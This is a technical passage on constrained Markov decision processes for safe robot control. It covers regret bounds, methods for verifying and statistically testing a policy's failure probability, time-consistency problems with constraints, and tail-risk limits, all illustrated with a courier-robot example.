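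The theory explains little of this success, as Mestres and colleagues say. Suppose the chance that a batch's random error exceeds 0.01 must be at most one in a million. The squatting policy has more than 160,000 parameters, so if each component of a sampled gradient is at most 1 in absolute value, the theorem requires about 90 billion episodes per update. The experiment used 4,096 parallel simulations and ran each for about half a second between updates.

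The guaranteed recovery from an unsafe start is also very slow at the humanoid's settings, $\alpha = 2 \times 10^{-5}$ and $h = 0.5$. Over the roughly 6,000 updates of the squatting run, it would reduce an initial excess by only 6%.

The experiments also replaced the exact failure probability in the constraint with the smoothed, discounted cost described earlier, because assigning a cost of 1 to an unsafe episode tended to stall learning, perhaps because the signal was so rare. The tests are therefore good evidence that the method works on these robots, but anyone who needs the robot's failure rate has to measure it.

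### How many episodes learning takes

*Regret* is the learner's total cost over $K$ episodes minus the optimal policy's expected total cost over the same number of episodes. If regret grows more slowly than $K$, the average regret per episode tends to zero.

Without budgets, the theory for total costs is nearly complete. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path*, stress what sets these problems apart: the learner's own actions determine how long an episode lasts, and no limit on its length is known beforehand. Their bound did not require a minimum cost per step, which an earlier one had. Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Regret for Stochastic Shortest Path*, then reached the best possible rate. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is

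$$\sqrt{(B^2 + B)\,|S|\,|A|\,K},$$

where $B$ bounds the optimal policy's expected cost from any state, and $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. For a courier that only wants to save time, $B = 2$. Over 10,000 deliveries, the formula gives about 350 extra steps, or 0.035 per delivery, before constants and logarithms.

With budgets, the learner also has a regret for each constraint. If this regret lets episodes below the budget offset episodes above it, the circling multiplier method looks acceptable, because its average failure probability is 7%. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) uses a definition that does not allow this cancellation. For episodes with a fixed number of steps, it proves that a multiplier method with added regularisation, which damps the circling, has regret of order $K^{13/14}$ for both the reward and the constraints. The bound on the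 average loss therefore falls like $K^{-1/14}$, and halving it takes $2^{14}$, or about 16,000, times as many episodes. The theorem shows that learning without cancellation is possible, but the rate is too slow to help plan an experiment.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Stochastic Stopping Time* (Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2024) studies a problem closer to the one with absorbing states. Its safety condition is undiscounted and requires the process to reach a target while avoiding unsafe states. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues class the paper's algorithm with methods that learn the transition probabilities and solve linear programs.

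None of these results covers the general constrained shortest-path problem, which has unknown probabilities, limits on several undiscounted totals, and policies that may never finish. A published regret bound for that case is hard to find. If the task has a real deadline, the modeller can add a clock to the state and use the results for episodes of fixed length.

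## Testing whether a finished policy meets its limit

A finished policy can still exceed its limit because the solver stopped early, the learner's estimates were biased, or the simulator cut episodes short. An operator with a model can calculate the failure probability. Otherwise, the operator has to run episodes and count the failures. Even a policy that passes meets its limit only on average over all episodes, which may be a weaker guarantee than the operator wanted.

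### Calculating the failure probability

Once the policy is fixed, no choices remain. Let $Q$ be the matrix of transition probabilities among the non-absorbing states, as before, and let $f(x)$ be the chance that the next step from $x$ leads to failure. The failure probabilities $p(x)$ then solve a set of linear equations:

$$p = f + Qp, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = (I-Q)^{-1}f.$$

At each step, the courier policy that picks "fast" with probability 0.21 fails with probability 0.0184 and stays at the depot with probability 0.7368, so $p = 0.0184/0.2632 = 7\%$, as intended.

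For large models, software often uses value iteration instead, which starts from zero and repeatedly replaces $p$ by $f + Qp$. After $k$ sweeps, the result is the probability of failing within $k$ steps, which is never more than the true value. For always-slow, the first five sweeps give 1%, 1.8%, 2.4%, 3.0% and 3.4%, but the true value is 5%. Stopping after five sweeps leaves out as many failures as the five-step time limit discussed earlier.

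Most programs stop when a sweep changes no value by more than a small tolerance, but the remaining error can be larger than that tolerance. For always-slow, the error is four times the last change, and if the robot stayed at the depot with probability 0.9999, it would be 9,999 times the last change. In *Sound Value Iteration*, Quatmann and Katoen (2018) tested two widely used programs, PRISM and Storm, on a small example where the probability of reaching a target is 0.75. With a tolerance of one in a million, both returned 0.7248. Such an underestimate is cautious if the target is a goal, but makes the policy look safer than it is if the target is a failure.

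### Bounds from above

*Interval iteration* runs a second sequence that decreases from 1. For always-slow, the upper value after $k$ sweeps is $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.8^k$, which drops below 7% at the 18th sweep. The operator can stop there, because the true value lies between the two sequences. The method needs equations with a single solution. A robot that waits forever has the equation $p = p$, so its upper value stays at 1 unless the software deals with such states first. Interval iteration can also be slow, and needed roughly 300,000 sweeps on Quatmann and Katoen's example.

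Their own method, *sound value iteration*, tracks two numbers for each state: the probability $F_k(x)$ of failing within $k$ steps, and the probability $S_k(x)$ of still running after $k$ steps. Let $u$ be the highest failure probability from any non-absorbing state. A robot in that worst state either fails within $k$ steps or is still running and then faces a risk of at most $u$, so $u \le F_k + S_k u$, and therefore $u \le F_k/(1-S_k)$. Nobody knows beforehand which state is the worst, so the bound uses the largest such ratio:

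$$p(x) \;\le\; F_k(x) + S_k(x)\,\max_y \frac{F_k(y)}{1-S_k(y)}.$$

The smallest ratio gives a lower bound in the same way. Both bounds require $k$ to be large enough that an episode from any state has some chance of ending within $k$ steps. For always-slow, a single sweep gives $0.01 + 0.8 \times 0.01/0.2 = 0.05$, which is exact because the depot is the only state. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) has a similar example, in which one sweep replaces 682 sweeps of two-sided iteration. On practical benchmarks, Quatmann and Katoen found an average speed-up of about 20%.

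Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019), in *Optimistic Value Iteration*, run ordinary value iteration, add a margin to the result, and then check whether the increased values are upper bounds. They are if another sweep raises none of them, that is, if the values $x$ satisfy $x \ge f + Qx$. The weight functions in the section on finite totals give upper bounds for the same reason. After five sweeps and a margin of one percentage point, the courier's guess is 4.36%. The next sweep raises it to 4.49%, so the guess fails the check. After ten sweeps, the guess is 5.46% and the next sweep lowers it to 5.37%, which proves that always-slow fails in at most 5.46% of episodes. Difficult models may need many guesses. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, whose shield needs upper bounds of this kind, list these three methods as the fastest they know and consider none of them clearly the best.

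The same check lets an operator verify a result without trusting the program that produced it. For always-slow, the limit itself passes the check, since $0.01 + 0.8 \times 0.07 = 0.066$ is below 0.07. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, treat any list of values that passes as a certificate, and provide a checker that they proved correct with a proof assistant. Because ordinary rounding errors usually spoil certificates from interval iteration, they round upper bounds upwards or move the values only part of the way at each sweep, and do the final check in exact fractions. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) verifies the solver itself, including its rounding.

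Proving that a policy *breaks* a limit takes more than reversing the inequality. A robot that waits forever never fails, but it satisfies $x \le x$ at $x = 0.5$, so the reversed inequality alone would accept a false lower bound of 0.5. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore also require every state with a positive lower bound to have a finite distance to failure, which the waiting robot does not have.

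### Counting failures in sampled episodes

A certificate is reliable only if the model's probabilities are accurate. If they are unknown or doubtful, the operator has to test the policy on sampled episodes.

Suppose that $n$ independent episodes produce no failures. If the true failure probability were $p$, this would happen with probability $(1-p)^n$. To claim at 95% confidence that the failure probability is below $p$, the operator needs this number to be at most 0.05, so

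$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

At 95% confidence, a claim that the policy fails in less than 1% of episodes requires 299 episodes without a failure, and a claim of less than 0.1% requires 2,995. A good policy can easily fail such a test. One that fails in 0.5% of episodes, half the permitted rate, completes 299 episodes without a failure only 22% of the time. A plan that tolerates one failure needs 473 episodes for the 1% claim. The operator must choose the plan beforehand, because repeating a failed test until it succeeds makes an unacceptable policy more likely to pass. With three attempts at the 299-episode test, a policy that fails in exactly 1% of episodes passes with probability 14% instead of 5%.

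When failures do occur, the *Clopper–Pearson interval* gives a range for the true rate. With $m$ failures in $n$ episodes, its upper end is the rate at which $m$ or fewer failures would have probability 2.5%, and its lower end is the rate at which $m$ or more would have that probability. For $0 < m < n$ the two ends are

$$B(0.025;\, m,\, n-m+1) \quad\text{and}\quad B(0.975;\, m+1,\, n-m),$$

where $B(q;\alpha,\beta)$ is the $q$-quantile of the beta distribution, a standard function in statistical software. If always-slow fails in 50 of 1,000 episodes, the interval runs from 3.7% to 6.5%. The policy passes a 7% limit and fails a 3% limit, and for a 4% limit the test is inconclusive.

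Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval because it contains the true rate with at least the stated probability, whatever the true rate is. The textbook interval, which adds and subtracts about two standard errors, can fall short of that probability. For example, always-slow has a 7.7% chance of no failures in 50 episodes, and the textbook interval then runs from 0% to 0% and misses the true rate. Stopping as soon as the interval is narrow enough is also unreliable, because the estimate and the width of its interval depend on each other. Of the ten tools they surveyed that choose the sample size for a required precision, only two used a method with a proven guarantee. Estimating any probability to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes at most 9,701 episodes with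 the Clopper–Pearson interval, compared with 18,445 with a simpler valid bound.

Constrained optimisation can make such tests difficult because the optimal policy may sit exactly at the limit. The optimal courier policy fails in exactly 7% of episodes, so a test is unlikely to show that its failure rate is below 7%, however many episodes it uses. The operator can solve the model with a stricter limit and test the resulting policy against the original one. With a limit of 6%, the courier takes 4.4 steps on average instead of 3.8, and the policy has an 80% chance of passing a one-sided test at 95% confidence with roughly 4,000 episodes. The always-slow policy, which fails in 5% of episodes, needs only about 1,000 for the same chance.

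Budgets on time or energy are harder to test, because one episode can cost almost any amount. Budde and colleagues describe a process that costs 1,000 with probability 0.001 and otherwise nothing, so its expected cost is 1. With 500 samples, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only about 39% of the time, which is roughly how often the expensive outcome appears in a set of that size. Samples alone cannot give an upper limit on the expected cost when the total is unbounded. A bound on episode length would help, but the one that Budde and colleagues derive from the number of states and the smallest transition probability is far too large to use. In a five-state example, it exceeds $10^8$ blocks of five steps. They also give a valid lower limit on the expected cost, which for 1,000 episodes is the average after replacing the largest 4.3% of the totals with zero. This limit can show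 that a policy exceeds its budget, but not that it stays within it.

### Episodes cut short

A test also has to cap the length of episodes, so it misses any failures after the cap. With a cap of 20 steps, 1.15% of always-slow episodes are still running at the cap, and the measured failure probability is 4.94% instead of the true 5%.

The missed failures are at most the share of unfinished episodes times the highest failure probability from any state where they might have stopped. An operator who knows nothing about that probability can count every unfinished episode as a failure. For always-slow this gives $4.94\% + 1.15\% \approx 6.1\%$, which still meets the 7% limit. The certificate $w = 0.10$ from the section on finite totals shows that no courier policy fails with probability above 10% from the depot, which reduces the bound to about 5.06%.

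| Cap | Failures seen | Still running | Bound if all of these fail | Bound if at most 10% of these fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 3.36% | 32.8% | 36.1% | 6.6% |
| 20 steps | 4.94% | 1.15% | 6.1% | 5.06% |
| 40 steps | 4.999% | 0.013% | 5.01% | 5.001% |

These figures are exact probabilities. With sampled episodes, the operator can apply the Clopper–Pearson interval to the combined count of failed and unfinished episodes. Raising the cap usually adds little simulation time because few episodes reach it. For always-slow, raising it from 20 steps to 40 increases the total by about 1%.

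### Who bears the risk

Suppose chance sends half of all episodes into a zone where the robot fails with probability 14%, and the other half into a zone with no risk. The policy fails in 7% of episodes and passes every test above, although customers in the risky zone face a failure probability of twice the limit. If the robot later spends 60% of its episodes in the risky zone, the failure rate rises to 8.4%.

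Testing each zone separately would reveal the difference but require more episodes. With five zones, the operator can limit the overall chance of a false pass to 5% by testing each at 99% confidence. Showing that the failure probability is below 1% in every zone then takes 459 episodes per zone with no failures.

Averaging over zones also means that replanning partway through an episode can change the policy. Without budgets, the rest of an optimal policy is optimal from any state it reaches, by Bellman's principle of optimality. Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, showed that a constrained process can have a single optimal policy that violates this principle.

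His example limits how often a process visits bad states in the long run, but the courier's failure probabilities fit it exactly. Half the parcels go to a district where the robot fails with probability 20% whatever it does, and the other half start at the usual depot. The overall failure limit is 12.5%. If the robot always takes the slow route from the depot, it fails in $0.5 \times 20\% + 0.5 \times 5\% = 12.5\%$ of episodes, so even one fast attempt would exceed the limit. But a planner that replans from the depot with the same 12.5% limit will choose always-fast, which fails with probability 10% and saves three steps. Following the new plan raises the overall failure probability to 15%.

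Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, reply that the second planner is using the wrong limit. The other district uses 10 of the 12.5 percentage points, so the remaining 2.5, spread over half the episodes, allow a failure probability of 5% from the depot. With that limit, the planner chooses always-slow again. They prove, under conditions that cover this example, that an optimal policy stays optimal from every state it reaches if the limit is adjusted in this way.

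They also see why Haviv might not be satisfied. The robot at the depot has to go slowly because of a district it can no longer enter. The adjustment can also make a limit far too loose. In their example, a person who wants to limit the chance of going broke can squander a lottery win and still meet the limit, because a win is so unlikely that what happens after it barely affects the average. Likewise, if 99% of parcels leave the depot by the slow route, a 7% limit leaves 2.05 percentage points for the other 1%, so the robot could wreck itself on all of those.

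The problem can also arise with a single depot. One optimal policy for the original courier problem takes the fast route with probability 0.8 at the first attempt and the slow route after that, and fails in 7% of episodes. If the robot replans after every attempt with a fresh 7% limit, it takes the fast route with probability 0.8 every time. Each plan meets the limit, but the robot fails in $0.042/0.44 \approx 9.5\%$ of episodes.

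*On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning* (2023) points out that any task with both a target and an unsafe set has the structure behind Haviv's example, and recasts the problem as a zero-sum game. A more direct fix is to pass the remaining allowance to the next planner, as the shields in the previous section do. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) derives such an allowance, the "risk-to-go", and uses it to resolve Haviv's example. Passing on the allowance makes successive plans agree, but a plan can still take a large risk in a state it is unlikely to reach.

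### Limits at every state

Haviv's own remedy was to require every run to meet the limit. Chong and colleagues note that no policy can do this in his example, because half the runs enter the bad district. If a failure either happens or doesn't, applying a 7% limit to every run would forbid failure altogether.

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) proposes something less strict. Its example is a rover that must choose between two tunnels. Rocky ground causes 10 units of damage, and the expected damage may be at most 5. Tunnel B is clear, while tunnel A is more rewarding but rocky with probability 0.5. In half the runs, a noisy sensor reading raises that probability to 0.8, so the expected damage in tunnel A is 8. In the other half, the expected damage is 2. Because the average is 5, the optimal policy enters tunnel A even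 after the bad reading, although the rover could still take tunnel B. The policy is deterministic, so banning randomised policies would not prevent this.

One remedy is to apply the limit after every possible history, so that the expected cost of the steps already taken plus the expected cost still to come must stay within the original budget. It can be proved that some deterministic policy is then optimal and that Bellman's principle holds again.

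Taken literally, this rule excludes every courier policy. Each slow attempt adds 0.01 to the expected failure cost, even if the robot survives it. After three unsuccessful attempts the total is 0.03, and the future risk is at least 0.05, so the sum is at least 0.08, which exceeds the limit. A more suitable rule for absorbing failures limits the failure probability from each state where the robot is still running. As the comparison of courier policies showed, the policy that randomises at every step meets this rule, but the one that draws a route at the start does not. However, Ho and colleagues' result about deterministic policies no longer applies. Even a single fast attempt followed by slow ones fails with probability 7.5%, so always-slow is the only deterministic policy that meets the rule.

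Requiring the limit to hold at every state can force a slower policy. Suppose half the parcels leave from a depot with no risk, the rest leave from the courier's depot, and the limit is 5%. If the limit applies to the average over all parcels, the robot can meet it by always going fast from the courier's depot, which takes 2 steps. If the limit applies at each depot, the robot needs 5 steps from there. If the risk at some state is above the limit whatever the robot does, no policy can meet the limit at every state. Chong and colleagues recommend limiting only what decisions can affect, which in Haviv's example means exempting the bad district.

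### Limits on bad episodes

When costs can build up within an episode, the average also doesn't show how they are distributed among episodes. An expected total of 1 could mean one violation in every episode, or 100 violations in 1% of them. The second is worse if harm grows faster than the number of violations in an episode.

One way to distinguish them is to limit the *average value at risk*, the mean total in the worst episodes. For a total $Y$ and a level $\tau$, it is

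$$\mathrm{AVaR}_\tau(Y) = \min_s \left\{ s + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(Y-s,\,0)]}{1-\tau} \right\}.$$

At $\tau = 0.95$, this is the mean over the worst 5% of episodes. It equals 1 for the policy with one violation per episode and 20 for the other, so a limit of 5 would reject only the second. It also separates courier policies that the original problem treats as equal:

| Policy | Average steps | Average steps in the slowest 5% |
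|---|---|---|
| slow four or five times, then fast | 3.8 | 9.1 |
| draws at every step | 3.8 | 13.6 |
| draws once at the start | 3.8 | 16.1 |

Carpin and colleagues minimise this measure for total costs. The best action may depend on the cost accumulated so far, so they add that cost, rounded to a grid, and the elapsed time to the state. With 100 cost levels and a time-out of 100 steps, the model becomes up to 10,000 times larger. They then solve a linear program for each of several trial values of $s$, since they know of no efficient way to find the best $s$ and the best policy together. The same programs could limit the measure instead of minimising it, because for a fixed $s$ it is linear in the expected visits.

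If the model has $n$ states, no step costs more than $\bar K$, and $\gamma$ is a lower bound on the probability of absorption within $n$ steps, their time-out after $d$ steps lowers the optimal value by at most

$$\frac{n\bar K}{1-\tau}\cdot\frac{(1-\gamma)^{\lfloor (d+1)/n \rfloor}}{\gamma}.$$

The courier model has one depot state, one merged absorbing state and $\gamma = 0.2$, so a time-out of 100 steps changes the result for the courier's time by less than 0.003 steps. In larger models $\gamma$ can be very small, which makes the required time-out very long.

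In one test of the method, a robot had to reach a goal within 15 time units, and a failed move used up time but did not end the mission. In 1,000 simulated runs, the policy with the lowest average time took 15 units or more 61 times. The risk-averse policy did so fewer than 30 times, but its average time was higher.

An operator who cares about a particular threshold can limit the probability of crossing it. Suppose at most 5% of deliveries may take more than ten steps. The modeller adds a step counter that stops at "over ten" and assigns a cost of 1 when the counter reaches that value. The linear program still applies, with up to 11 times as many states. This limit doesn't account for how far an episode exceeds the threshold.

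Markov's inequality avoids the larger model by replacing the limit on probability with a limit on expectation, since a non-negative total reaches $m$ with probability at most its expectation divided by $m$. Khonji notes that such substitutes are safe but can be arbitrarily far from optimal. To pass this test for the ten-step rule, the courier's expected time would have to be at most $0.05 \times 11 = 0.55$ steps, which is impossible, even though always-fast takes more than ten steps in only 0.1% of episodes.

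Testing a tail limit also takes more episodes. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) uses a confidence band around the whole distribution of totals to estimate percentiles and average value at risk. With 1,000 episodes and 95% confidence, the band extends 4.3 percentage points either way, almost as much as the 5% tail. With 10,000 episodes, it extends 1.4 points. If the total has no known maximum, the band gives no upper limit on the average in the tail, however many episodes are run.

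These tail measures are unnecessary for a single absorbing failure, because its expected total cost is the failure probability $p$, which determines the whole distribution. The average value at risk is the smaller of 1 and $p/(1-\tau)$, so at $\tau = 0.95$, limiting it to 0.6 is the same as limiting the failure probability to 3%.
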